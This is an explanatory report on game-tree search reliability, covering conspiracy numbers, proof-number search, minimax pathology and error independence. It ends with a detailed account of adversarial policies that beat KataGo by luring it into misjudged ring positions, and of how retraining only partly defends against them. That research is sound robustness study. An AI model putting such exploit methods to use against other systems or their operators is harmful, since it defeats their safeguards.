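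Chess programmers already knew that forced moves deserve deeper search. McAllester and Yuret (2002) observed that MAX's lower bound depends on whether MAX's own moves are forced, but not on whether MIN's replies are, because MAX's strategy already covers every reply. If MAX had a second good move at some point, the bound can still hold even if the first was misjudged. The same is true of MIN's upper bound with the sides exchanged.

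Suppose White gives a series of checks, each with only one legal reply, while White has other good moves at every turn. Black has no alternative if one of the replies turns out to be bad, so the program should examine Black's defense deeply. White's lower bound is much less vulnerable to a wrong evaluation, because White can choose another move. The program can't account for this difference with a single depth for the whole line, so McAllester and Yuret gave each position two depths, one for each side's strategy. They named the method alpha-beta-conspiracy search, or ABC, and proved two theorems relating it to conspiracy numbers. ABC needs only two counts, one for raising the value by a fixed margin and one for lowering it, so it takes less computation than keeping a count for every value.

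The work circulated as an internal report from 1993. The *ICGA Journal* republished it in 2002 with a note that insiders often cited it but few others knew it. Vu and colleagues found little later analysis or application of the method.

The best-known program this work may have influenced is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. McAllester has written that conspiracy numbers and ABC influenced its design. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give more limited credit in a footnote in *Deep Blue*, where they acknowledge McAllester and Yuret for the idea of separate depths, "though not in the context of a credit system".

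In the credit system, a side earned credit when its move scored better than all the alternatives by more than a set margin, or was forced in some other way. Once a side's credit exceeded two plies (a ply is one move by one player), the program exchanged the excess for deeper search, rounding up to whole plies. A credit of 2.5 gave one extra ply and a credit of 3.25 gave two, and the other side lost the same amount of credit. Campbell and colleagues kept separate accounts for the two sides because both may be forced along the main line of play, and a shared account would have made the search explode.

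Deep Blue used the same device as ABC but for a different reason. The search that Campbell and colleagues describe gives credit for forced moves without counting conspirators. The influence McAllester claims is plausible, but the 1997 match did not test conspiracy numbers, and Campbell and colleagues attribute the win to no single factor. After Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue 4 to 2 in 1996, the team judged the search acceptable and spent most of its time on the evaluator. The team also more than doubled the number of chess chips.

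### Demanding a second strategy

Lorenz and colleagues at the University of Paderborn stayed closer to the original count. Their controlled conspiracy-number search requires more than one proof of each bound that supports the chosen move. The proofs must be leaf-disjoint strategies, meaning they establish the same bound but share no leaf, so changing one leaf can break only one proof.

For example, in the earlier tree T, MAX chooses between a, worth 0.7, and b, worth 0.3. To prove that a is worth at least 0.7, MAX needs one good move after each of MIN's two replies. MAX has three such moves each time, so the tree contains three leaf-disjoint strategies for that bound. To prove that b is worth at most 0.3, MIN needs one reply that keeps the value at or below 0.3 whichever of the three moves MAX then makes. MIN has two such replies, so there are two leaf-disjoint strategies for this bound.

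It also takes 3 conspirators to lower a and 2 to raise b. The counts of strategies and conspirators always match because they follow the same recursion. When the side whose bound it is is to move, the recursion adds the counts for the different moves, and when the other side is to move, it takes the smallest count among the replies.

The program passes its demands down the tree. If it needs two leaf-disjoint strategies for MAX's lower bound, it can split the demand at a MAX node, requiring one strategy after each of two moves. If only one move is good enough, that move receives the whole demand, and the search continues below it until a second option appears or the game ends. At a MIN node, every reply receives the full demand. The roles of MAX and MIN nodes are reversed for the upper bounds on rival moves. The program also requires the leaves to lie at least a set distance from the root,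 so a shallow tree isn't enough. One downward pass selects a whole set of leaves to expand, whereas the original search worked on one conspirator at a time.

Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues (1995) found the algorithm stronger than alpha-beta on a recognized set of tactical test positions. They claimed only that it could "play reasonably" in quiet positions, based on one tournament. The difference fits the design, since requiring alternatives makes the program search forcing lines deeply.

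Lorenz later built the chess program P.ConNerS on a parallel version of this search. According to the program's site, as reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, the search was meant to guarantee that the result would stay the same even if one leaf value changed. In this report's terms, that is a decision conspiracy number of at least 2. The site compared this to a global arrangement of singular extensions, a common technique of searching deeper after a move that is much better than its alternatives.

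P.ConNerS evaluated each leaf with a small alpha-beta search two moves deep, according to *P.ConNerS*, the tournament record of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA). One wrong score from the underlying evaluator can be enough to change the result of such a search, so requiring two leaves protects against one wrong score in total, but not against one in each of the two small searches.

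P.ConNerS won the International Paderborn Computer Chess Championship in February 1999, but at the world championship there that year it scored 3 points from 7 games in a field of 30 programs. In July 2000 it won the 10th Grandmaster Tournament in Lippstadt, and Lorenz described it as the first program to win a highly ranked grandmaster event. It ran about 50 times faster on 159 processors than on one, an efficiency of about 31 per cent. Campbell and colleagues estimated 8 to 12 per cent for the full Deep Blue system, though on very different hardware. A large group of processors could evidently share the work even though the search trees were irregular.

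Lorenz also proved that, in a model with random evaluation errors, the number of leaf-disjoint strategies governs how likely the root value is to be wrong.

### Proof-number search

Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues published in 1994, is the most successful offshoot of the idea. It replaces estimated scores with a yes-or-no question, such as whether MAX can force a win. Each position is proved, disproved or still unknown, and only the rules of the game can prove or disprove a leaf.

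The proof number of a position is the smallest number of unknown leaves that would have to be wins to prove that the position is a win. The program computes it in the same way as the conspiracy number for raising a value. The disproof number counts the leaves needed to refute the win, and the program computes it in the same way as the conspiracy number for lowering a value. Starting at the root, the program follows the child with the lowest proof number at MAX's turns and the lowest disproof number at MIN's turns, then expands the leaf it reaches.

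If all four leaves of Schaeffer's tree were unknown, the root would have a proof number of 2, through either B or C. If D turned out to be a win, proving B would require only E, so the program would search E next. If E then turned out not to be a win, MIN could refute B by choosing it, so the program would turn to C.

Proof-number search answers a yes-or-no question, so it avoids the problem of thousands of possible scores. *Proof-Number Search and its Variants* credits later depth-first versions with solving the method's memory problem. Vu and colleagues call the method very successful at solving games and cite the 2007 solution of checkers. They also note that it can solve endgames but can't choose a move in the opening or middle game, because the ends of the lines of play are too far away.

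A finished proof relies only on completed games, so an adversary has no evaluations to corrupt and the proof's conspiracy number is infinite. A program that must move before it has a proof still needs an evaluator.

### Why alpha-beta remained the standard

In the 1990s, Schaeffer and Plaat's *New Advances in Alpha-Beta Searching* listed conspiracy numbers among the alternatives to alpha-beta that were promising in theory but had yet to show results in practice. Alpha-beta had been improved over three decades, with additions such as tables of positions already searched and better ways to guess which move to examine first. When their chess program Phoenix could cut off a branch at a deeply searched position, the first move it examined was enough to do so more than 90 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and Plaat also showed that SSS*, the algorithm van der Meulen had used for comparison, was a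 special case of alpha-beta and performed no better in their chess tests.

There is a more basic reason too. With w moves per position and a look-ahead of d, the smallest tree that establishes the minimax value has

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves. For ten moves and a look-ahead of six, that is 1,999 leaves out of a million. This tree contains one strategy for each bound and nothing to spare, so it can guarantee a conspiracy number of only 1.

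If equally good alternatives were always available, finding a second leaf-disjoint strategy for each bound would roughly double the number of leaves. With the same extra effort, alpha-beta could search about 0.6 of a move deeper. That seems a small sacrifice for the extra safety, but forced lines have no equally good alternatives near the root, so the program may have to search much deeper to find them. A designer who wants to win games has to consider whether using that time elsewhere would improve play more. Stockfish was still using alpha-beta in 2017.

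Tournament results are weak evidence of resistance to attack. They depend on the evaluator, the hardware, the opening preparation and the search, and seven games are too few to separate these effects. A strong result does show that a program's errors were rare enough, or hard enough to exploit, for it to do well against the opponents it met. But those opponents had a few hours per game to find good moves, not thousands of games against a copy of the program to find a kind of position that it always misjudged.

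Deep Thought 2, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a known weakness of this sort. Its evaluation hardware could not recognize bishops of opposite colors, which make a draw much more likely in the endgame. Without a correction, it could overrate every such leaf for the side that was ahead, and two leaf-disjoint strategies that ended in these positions would both be wrong. Campbell and colleagues report that the team added a software patch, but it slowed the machine and caused many anomalies where the software and hardware searches met. Deep Thought 2 still won the ACM Computer Chess Championships of 1991 and 1994.

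## Why does independence of errors make a high count reassuring?

If an evaluator misjudges each leaf with probability p, and the errors are independent, then n particular leaves are all wrong with probability pⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, that is one in ten thousand for two leaves and one in a million for three. A high conspiracy number is reassuring because each extra leaf that must be misjudged to overturn the result makes that error much less likely. But there may be many sets of n leaves that could overturn the result, so pⁿ isn't the probability that the root is wrong.

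### Why strategies and conspirators match

Strategies, the subtrees that McAllester and Yuret used to prove bounds on the root value, connect the count to this probability. To break MAX's lower bound of v, a conspiracy must lower at least one leaf in every strategy that proves the bound. Leaf-disjoint strategies share no leaves, so if n of them prove the bound, breaking it takes at least n conspirators.

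In a tree where no position appears twice, n conspirators are also enough. The proof works upwards from the leaves:

- A leaf that scores v or more is a strategy on its own, and lowering it takes one change. A leaf below v provides no strategy and needs no change. A finished game with a score of v or more counts as an unlimited supply of strategies, because nothing can lower it.
- At a MAX node, a strategy uses only one of the moves. Strategies that use different moves can't share a leaf, so the numbers for the moves add. The costs of lowering the moves add too.
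- At a MIN node, a strategy has to cover every reply. If three replies have 3, 5 and 2 leaf-disjoint strategies below them, we can combine these into only two complete strategies before the third reply runs out. The cost of lowering the node is also 2, the smallest of the three.

The two counts start equal and follow the same rules, so they are equal at the root. Exchanging the players gives the same result for upper bounds.

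Positions that two move orders can reach break this equality. Suppose MAX has three moves and MIN has two replies to each, but the six lines of play lead to only three different positions, X, Y and Z, all of which score v or more:

| MAX's move | Positions MIN can choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | X or Y |
| 2 | Y or Z |
| 3 | X or Z |

The plain recursion treats these as six separate leaves and gives a conspiracy number of 3, one for each move. But an adversary needs to corrupt only two evaluations, because lowering X and Y spoils all three moves, while lowering X alone leaves move 2 intact. Any two of MAX's strategies share a position, so a leaf-disjoint set can contain only one strategy. The risk depends on the adversary's count of 2, since the root falls below v if at least two of the three positions are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³.

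### Errors as coin tosses

In *Error analysis in minimax trees*, Lorenz and Monien (2004) modelled an evaluator's errors as independent coin tosses, each with probability p of error. They proved that searching a game tree is useful if and only if at least two leaf-disjoint strategies prove the root value. They also proved that with n such strategies, the probability of a wrong root value shrinks like pⁿ when p is small.

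A short argument shows where the power comes from. Suppose the root's true value is at least v, exactly n leaf-disjoint strategies prove this, and a wrong evaluation is one that puts a leaf on the wrong side of v. If the program scores the root below v, every one of the n strategies must contain a wrong leaf. A strategy with m leaves contains one with probability at most m × p. Because the strategies share no leaves and the errors are independent, we can multiply these probabilities, and the root is wrong with probability at most

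m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × pⁿ.

The probability also has a minimum. We know that some n leaves can overturn the root together. If those n are wrong and all the others are right, the root is wrong. In a tree with L leaves, this happens with probability

pⁿ × (1 − p)^(L − n),

which is close to pⁿ when p is small. The true probability lies between these two limits, and both are proportional to pⁿ for small p.

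If n is 1, the root is wrong with a probability of at least about p. The program could have done about as well by applying the evaluator directly to the root, provided the evaluator is equally reliable there. If n is 2 or more, the search is more reliable than direct evaluation once p is small enough, and its advantage grows as p falls. This supports the rule in P.ConNerS that changing a single leaf must never be enough to change the result.

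### The calculation for tree T

Suppose the scores drawn in tree T are the true ones, 0.7 for every leaf after a and 0.3 for every leaf after b. Suppose also that the evaluator has a 1 per cent chance of confusing the two scores at each leaf, independently of its errors at other leaves.

For b to look as good as a, at least one of the three leaves must be wrong after both of MIN's replies. The probability is

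(1 − (1 − p)³)² = 0.0297² ≈ 0.00088.

For a to look as bad as b, all three leaves under at least one reply must be wrong, which has a probability of about 2p³, or two in a million. Overall, the program misjudges the choice about once in 1,100 searches. If it applied the same evaluator directly to b, it would overrate b once in 100 times.

When p is small, the first probability is close to 9p², which gives 0.0009 here. The exponent 2 is the decision conspiracy number. The factor 9 is the number of different conspiracies of that size, because the adversary can choose any of three leaves after one reply and any of three after the other. More generally, the probability is about

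N × pⁿ,

where n is the decision conspiracy number and N is the number of conspiracies with n members. An evaluator with a tenth of the errors would make the wrong choice in T about a hundredth as often.

### How rare the errors must be

In large trees, N can be so big that the count alone says little about the risk. Take the earlier tree with ten moves per position and a look-ahead of six, and suppose all its million leaves are truly worth v or more. Lowering the root below v takes 1,000 conspirators. MIN makes the last move before the leaves, so a MIN node just above them falls if any of its ten leaves is wrong. The MAX node above it falls only if all ten of its children do. If each leaf is wrong with probability q, that MAX node is wrong with probability

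(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)¹⁰.

Applying this formula three times gives the probability for the root.

| Chance that each leaf is wrong | Chance that the root is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 10^−909 |
| 15 per cent | about 4 in 10 million |
| 20 per cent | almost certain |

The conspiracy number is 1,000 in every row, but the outcome switches at a critical value of q, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. For ten moves per position, this is about 16.5 per cent. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) shows that, in general, each further level drives the probability towards 0 when q is below the critical value and towards 1 when q is above it. The critical value is 38.2 per cent for two moves per position, and it falls towards zero as the number of moves grows.

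Independence is therefore reassuring only if errors are also fairly rare. The first row also gives reason to doubt the independence assumption itself. An error chance of 10^−909 is not believable for any program, because an ordinary programming mistake is vastly more likely. When a calculation gives such a number, almost all the remaining risk lies in whatever the model left out.

### Chance and averages

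Doerr and Lorenz (2006), in *Error Propagation in Game Trees*, extended the result from won or lost positions to positions with general values. They showed that the largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies exactly describes how the quality of the root value depends on the quality of the leaf evaluations. Their proof factorises polynomials, which arise because the probability of a wrong root value is a polynomial in p. The exponent we want is the number of times p divides this polynomial, which begins 9p² − 18p³ for b in tree T.

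They then added random events such as die rolls, and the match no longer held. Having many leaf-disjoint strategies still protects the root value, but a root value can now be well protected without them.

For example, suppose a random event leads to one of three positions with equal probability, and the program averages their scores to test whether the average is at least one half. All three positions are truly wins, with a score of 1. If the evaluator scores one of them as a loss, with a score of 0, the average is still two thirds. It takes two errors to bring the average below one half, to one third. But a strategy has to cover every outcome of the random event, just as it has to cover every reply by the opponent. The only strategy uses all three positions, so the strategy count is 1 even though no single error can change the answer.

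The average works as a majority vote. The probability of failure is 3p² − 2p³, as it was for X, Y and Z. In both cases the number of conspirators gives the right exponent, while the number of leaf-disjoint strategies gives one that is too low. The extra protection depends on how far the average is above the bound. If we required an average of 0.9, a single error would cause a failure.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

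In some models, searching deeper makes minimax results less reliable, even when errors are independent and rare. Several researchers found this effect, known as minimax pathology, in the early 1980s while trying to prove roughly the opposite.

Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, presents one of these models, first published in 1980. Every position has w moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. Wins and losses fall at random among neighbouring positions, and the evaluator makes rare, independent errors. If k is the share of positions that are lost for the player to move, then

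k = (1 − k)^w,

because a position is lost only if all w moves lead to positions that the opponent wins.

Beal works out how an error rate of p at the leaves changes one move higher up. In a lost position, an error at any of the w children makes the position look won, so the error rate there is about w × p. A won position with only one winning move has an error rate of about p, because it looks lost if the evaluator misjudges that move. If there are two or more winning moves, one error does no harm. Adding up these cases multiplies the average error rate by

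w × k / (1 − k)

for every move of look-ahead. The factor is 1.24 with two moves per position, 1.97 with ten and 2.82 with forty. With ten moves per position and a look-ahead of six, an error rate of 0.1 per cent at the leaves becomes nearly 6 per cent at the root.

This doesn't contradict Lorenz and Monien, because many positions in Beal's model have a conspiracy number of 1. The growth factor over six moves is about 58, which is also the average number of leaves that could each change the root's value alone. The independence of the errors doesn't help here because the tree has too few alternatives.

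Independence of errors differs from independence of true values. Errors are independent if knowing that one leaf is misjudged gives no information about whether another is, and true values are independent if knowing that one position is won gives no information about its neighbours. Independent errors make a high count valuable, but independent true values make it hard to obtain.

Nau tested the effect of true values with two board games. In both, the players take turns cutting a board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square decides the winner. In P-games, which Judea Pearl invented, each square is a win for one side or the other at random. In N-games, every move in the tree carries a random +1 or −1, and the winner at a square depends on the sum along the path to it. Squares with most of their path in common therefore tend to have the same winner. The evaluator in both games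 was the share of the remaining squares that favored a player. Nau measured how often the search would prefer a winning move to a losing one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With seven moves left and five strips per cut, the results over 3,200 games of each kind were:

| Moves of look-ahead | Correct choices in P-games | Correct choices in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
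| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

The evaluator was much better at N-games to begin with, so the games differ in more than how similar their positions are. Still, deeper search clearly made the choices in P-games closer to guessing, while it removed most of the remaining errors in N-games.

Nau also tried another way of combining scores, which helps only a little. It treats each score as an independent probability of winning and multiplies the chances of failure. In tree T, three moves with a 0.7 chance each would give MAX a 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 chance after either reply, so a would be worth 0.973² = 0.947, while b would be worth 0.432. Two wrong leaves could still make b look better than a, but each would need a score of about 0.945 or more, compared with slightly more than 0.7 under minimax. The rule is weak because three similar positions may all be won or all be lost, in which case MAX's chance is 0.7,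 not 0.973.

This rule removed the pathology on P-games. Yet the program that used it won at most 55 per cent of its games against minimax in matches of 3,200 games at each depth, because one better decision rarely determines who wins. On N-games the two methods chose moves almost equally well. Althöfer (1988) outlined a proof that other generalized rules for passing scores up the tree are no better than minimax at correcting errors.

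### Why real games mostly escape

Deeper search usually does improve play in chess and checkers, so real games must differ from these models. Nau favored the explanation that nearby positions in real games are similar. A chess move changes the board only slightly, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, and a player who is winning often has more than one winning move. Such a position has several leaf-disjoint strategies, so the favorable part of Lorenz and Monien's theorem applies to it.

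Beal added similarity to the earlier model by giving all the children of some positions the same value. With 16 moves per position, look-ahead began to reduce errors once about 30 per cent of positions had children that were all alike. Beal then compared the model with the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, where every position's result is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, 17,773 positions had children that were all won or all lost, and only 2,870 had mixed children. Random values would have given about 5,000 and 15,000 respectively. To match the endgame, the model needed between 70 and 80 per cent of positions to have children that were all alike, depending on the pawn's file. At 70 per cent with eight moves per position, each further move of look-ahead reduces the model's error rate to about 57 per cent of its previous level.

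Pearl offered another explanation. In games like the P-games, an evaluator avoids pathology only if each further level of look-ahead cuts its errors by more than half, which is implausible. But real games can end early, for instance in checkmate, and a deeper search finds more of these endings, which have exact scores. No conspirator can change an exact score, so one finished game can secure the value of a whole branch.

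Abramson tested this on Pearl's board in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (1985), using two evaluators. The first counted squares. The second also recognized some patterns that guarantee a win, such as a complete row of winning squares, and gave them an exact score. Abramson ran 100 random games for each board size and depth. In every setting where the first evaluator made deeper search worse, the second did not. The remedy required only that the evaluator be certain about some positions in the middle of the tree, even if the game didn't end early.

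In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) gave an explanation that requires neither similarity nor early endings. If positions have real-numbered values, those values tend to lie further apart deeper in the tree. More leaves are then clearly won or clearly lost, so an error of ordinary size is less likely to put them on the wrong side of the threshold. In the notation used here, p falls with depth, which they showed is sufficient to remove the pathology.

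All these properties vary from position to position, and so does the benefit of search. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. These situations were more common than researchers had thought.

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) measured how often a move loses a winning position in chess. They took positions where a deep search by Stockfish showed the player to move was winning, and calculated the share of the other moves that would lose the win. The share was above 90 per cent in 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. Later in the game, either almost every move kept the win or almost none did in most positions. A search has many alternatives when almost every move wins, but when almost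 none do, it has to look further ahead for alternatives and may not find any.

They also generated artificial games in which they could set the share of alternatives that were losing moves. They scored the positions with random draws from the distribution of Stockfish's real evaluations, so the errors were independent by design. Minimax still became worse with depth when the share was 70 per cent or more.

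Monte Carlo tree search had the same problem in the subset of these games where every alternative to the right move loses. It can fail even when every leaf evaluation is correct. As the search looks further ahead, the share of won positions below a good move approaches the share below a bad one. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the moves' average values become nearly equal and its choice becomes close to a guess. Minimax, by contrast, can choose wrongly among fully searched moves only if at least one leaf evaluation is wrong. The proof requires an extreme setting that forces the visits to spread out, but in the experiments the effect appeared at much milder settings.

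### What depends on independence

The equality between strategies and conspirators holds even if errors are dependent, because it concerns only the shape of the tree. A wrong minimax value also still requires at least as many wrong leaves as the conspiracy number. The probability results do not carry over, because Lorenz and Monien's rule that two strategies make search useful, Doerr and Lorenz's extension of it, and the critical error rates for uniform trees all rely on multiplying the chances of separate errors. In tree T, if each leaf has a 1 per cent error rate, the chance that b looks as good as a can be anywhere from 0 to 3 per cent, depending on which errors occur together.

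Beal's consistency search, a method for deciding when to stop searching, has the same weakness. It stops at a position when the evaluator's direct score agrees with the score from looking one move further. Beal puts the chance that both scores are wrong at p², which assumes that their errors are independent. That assumption is weak because the same evaluator produces both scores, from positions only one move apart.

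Good results from deeper search don't show that errors are independent, either. Beal reports that minimax can improve play even when the leaf scores are random numbers unrelated to the positions. Minimax avoids pathology when similar positions tend to be won together, but an evaluator may also misjudge those positions together because they are similar.

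## Can an opponent make one evaluator wrong at many leaves at once?

An opponent can make one evaluator wrong at many leaves at once, at least in Go. A program that plays like a beginner has beaten KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 95 per cent of their games by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo's network misjudges. KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move, but the same network scored all of them.

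In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo trains and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. For each position, its network estimates the chance of winning (the value) and gives each possible move a probability (the policy).

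### Training against one victim

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues developed the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call the program under attack the victim and its opponent the adversary. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but could not read the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass.

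The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the victim and learned only from its own turns, so the training rewarded whatever beat this opponent. Its network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version. Later they also gave the victim more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

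The adversary also searched differently from an ordinary program, which picks its opponent's moves in the tree the same way it picks its own. At each of the victim's turns in the tree, the adversary ran the victim's network and sampled a reply from its policy output. The tree therefore contained the replies this victim was likely to make, including bad ones, so the adversary could choose moves that relied on a mistake a sound opponent would avoid.

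This model of the victim was imperfect because the policy output alone leaves out the victim's search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran a full search at each of the victim's turns. It predicted the victim better but multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits, which made it impractical against a victim that searches heavily.

### The passing attack

The first adversary exploited the way KataGo ended games. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones. Human players usually agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. The matches used computer rules that leave many of these stones on the board, but KataGo had trained under those rules and was set to use them.

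This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although in every game the value network gave KataGo more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning after KataGo's last move. The network predicted an average lead of about 135 points for KataGo when it was one move away from losing by 86.

A little search largely stopped the attack. Even when the adversary fully modelled KataGo's search, its win rate fell from 88 per cent against 8 visits to 8 per cent against 16. This is probably because the mistake comes just before the game ends. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the rules give an exact score, so the search has to look only two moves ahead to find the loss.

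To defend against the attack, Wang and colleagues also added a rule that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But the rule could force KataGo to play in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones and the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the protected version, although it lost to KataGo without the rule.

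### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The new adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Unlike the passing attack, this one kept working when KataGo searched.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
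| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Without the passing rule, the adversary still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the rule does not explain its wins. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

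A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small, apparently dead group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to enclose the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and still won by a huge margin. A person with only a few months' experience might have found that move, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring.

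The adversary plays poorly against opponents other than KataGo. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, who was new to Go, beat it. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing well.

The attack does not depend on a precise sequence of moves either. The team's expert learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine free stones at the start.

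### One error repeated across the tree

In most of the games the adversary won, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before collapsing. The adversary's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly.

Wang and colleagues traced the misjudgment to the ring itself. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without affecting the best move or the safety of any group. When they scored both positions without search, many versions of KataGo gave very different evaluations. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information about liberties around the ring without detecting where it started. It would then count the same liberties several times and score the group as very safe.

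This makes the same error likely at many leaves of the search tree. Each move adds only one stone, so a ring in the current position is still there in most positions the search reaches over the next few moves. If the ring causes an error, the network can repeat it at all of those leaves, so an adversary who gets one ring onto the board doesn't have to find a separate mistake for each leaf.

The averages also suggest that many evaluations were wrong in the same direction. Suppose a search averages 4,096 evaluations and reports a 99 per cent chance of winning. No evaluation can exceed 1, so at most 81 can be 0.5 or lower, and at least 4,015 must favour KataGo. If the ring can no longer be saved, KataGo is losing. Some of the 4,015 may still be correct, because the search also explores lines in which the adversary fails to finish the capture. But if the network's evaluations reflected the danger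 at most leaves, the lines that lead to the capture would have low scores, and the search would visit them more often, which would lower the average.

The policy may also be partly responsible. If it gives the saving move or the capture a very low probability, the search will rarely explore that move, and the result can be wrong for that reason. The experiments do not separate this effect from errors in the value. But the network's direct evaluations change sharply in the comparisons with broken rings, so poor exploration can't be the whole explanation.

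Neither Wang and colleagues nor the later study of KataGo described below reports conspiracy numbers or the scores of individual leaves, so the number of wrong evaluations behind each lost game is unknown. The minimax count would not apply directly to KataGo's search anyway, because KataGo averages its scores.

To measure how much search KataGo needed, the expert chose ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then searched these positions again with more visits.

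| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The team then took five positions from games the final version had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Independent errors would average out almost perfectly over a billion evaluations, so the errors must be strongly correlated or the search must have kept missing the important lines.

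### What more visits can correct

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, which is evidence that the network doesn't misjudge every reachable position in the same way. If it did, extra visits would only repeat the mistake. The adversary won 41 of 50 games (82 per cent) against KataGo at a million visits and 36 of 50 (72 per cent) at ten million. Chance could easily explain the difference between those two results, but the drop from 95.7 per cent at 4,096 visits is much too large to dismiss.

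Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons for it:

- The adversary predicts the victim from its policy output, and this prediction becomes less accurate as the victim searches more.
- A victim with a great deal of search differs more from the victims in the adversary's training.
- More search may make KataGo less inclined to build rings in the first place, even if it judges them no better.

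The ten deciding positions help rule these out as the full explanation. The ring was already on the board in all ten, and no adversary was choosing moves during the test. More visits still led KataGo to the right move in eight of them, so search does improve its judgment of these positions.

The adversary's own blunders also lower its win rate. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but the expert found that in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When the adversary modelled KataGo's search more fully, it found the right move in all five. KataGo therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games, although it lost only 41.

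Search can correct the error because the network usually scores a position properly once the capture is close, so deeper leaves can be right even if shallower ones are wrong. The search needs more visits when the capture lies further ahead, and the adversary learned to push it further away. In 25 of the adversary's wins against a low-search victim, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. In 25 wins against a victim using ten million visits, the average was 8.4. If the search considered just three options at each turn, two more moves would give it nine times as many lines to examine.

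### Retraining the network

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's training program started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against them at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring but in a slightly different way.

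Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks. By December 2023 KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, but a new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against that month's network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary to the training, and by May its win rate had dropped to 3 per cent. A further adversary, which built a larger and longer ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the May network at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, took about 9 per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

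Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defense. They trained a victim against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. Each victim learned to win most games against the adversaries it had already met, but the ninth-round adversary still beat the final victim in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Two other adversaries, trained without access to the victims from earlier rounds, often won when the victim used 512 visits but hardly ever when it used 4,096.

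| Victim | Adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic adversary | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adversary with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | First separate adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
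| Victim after nine rounds | Second separate adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

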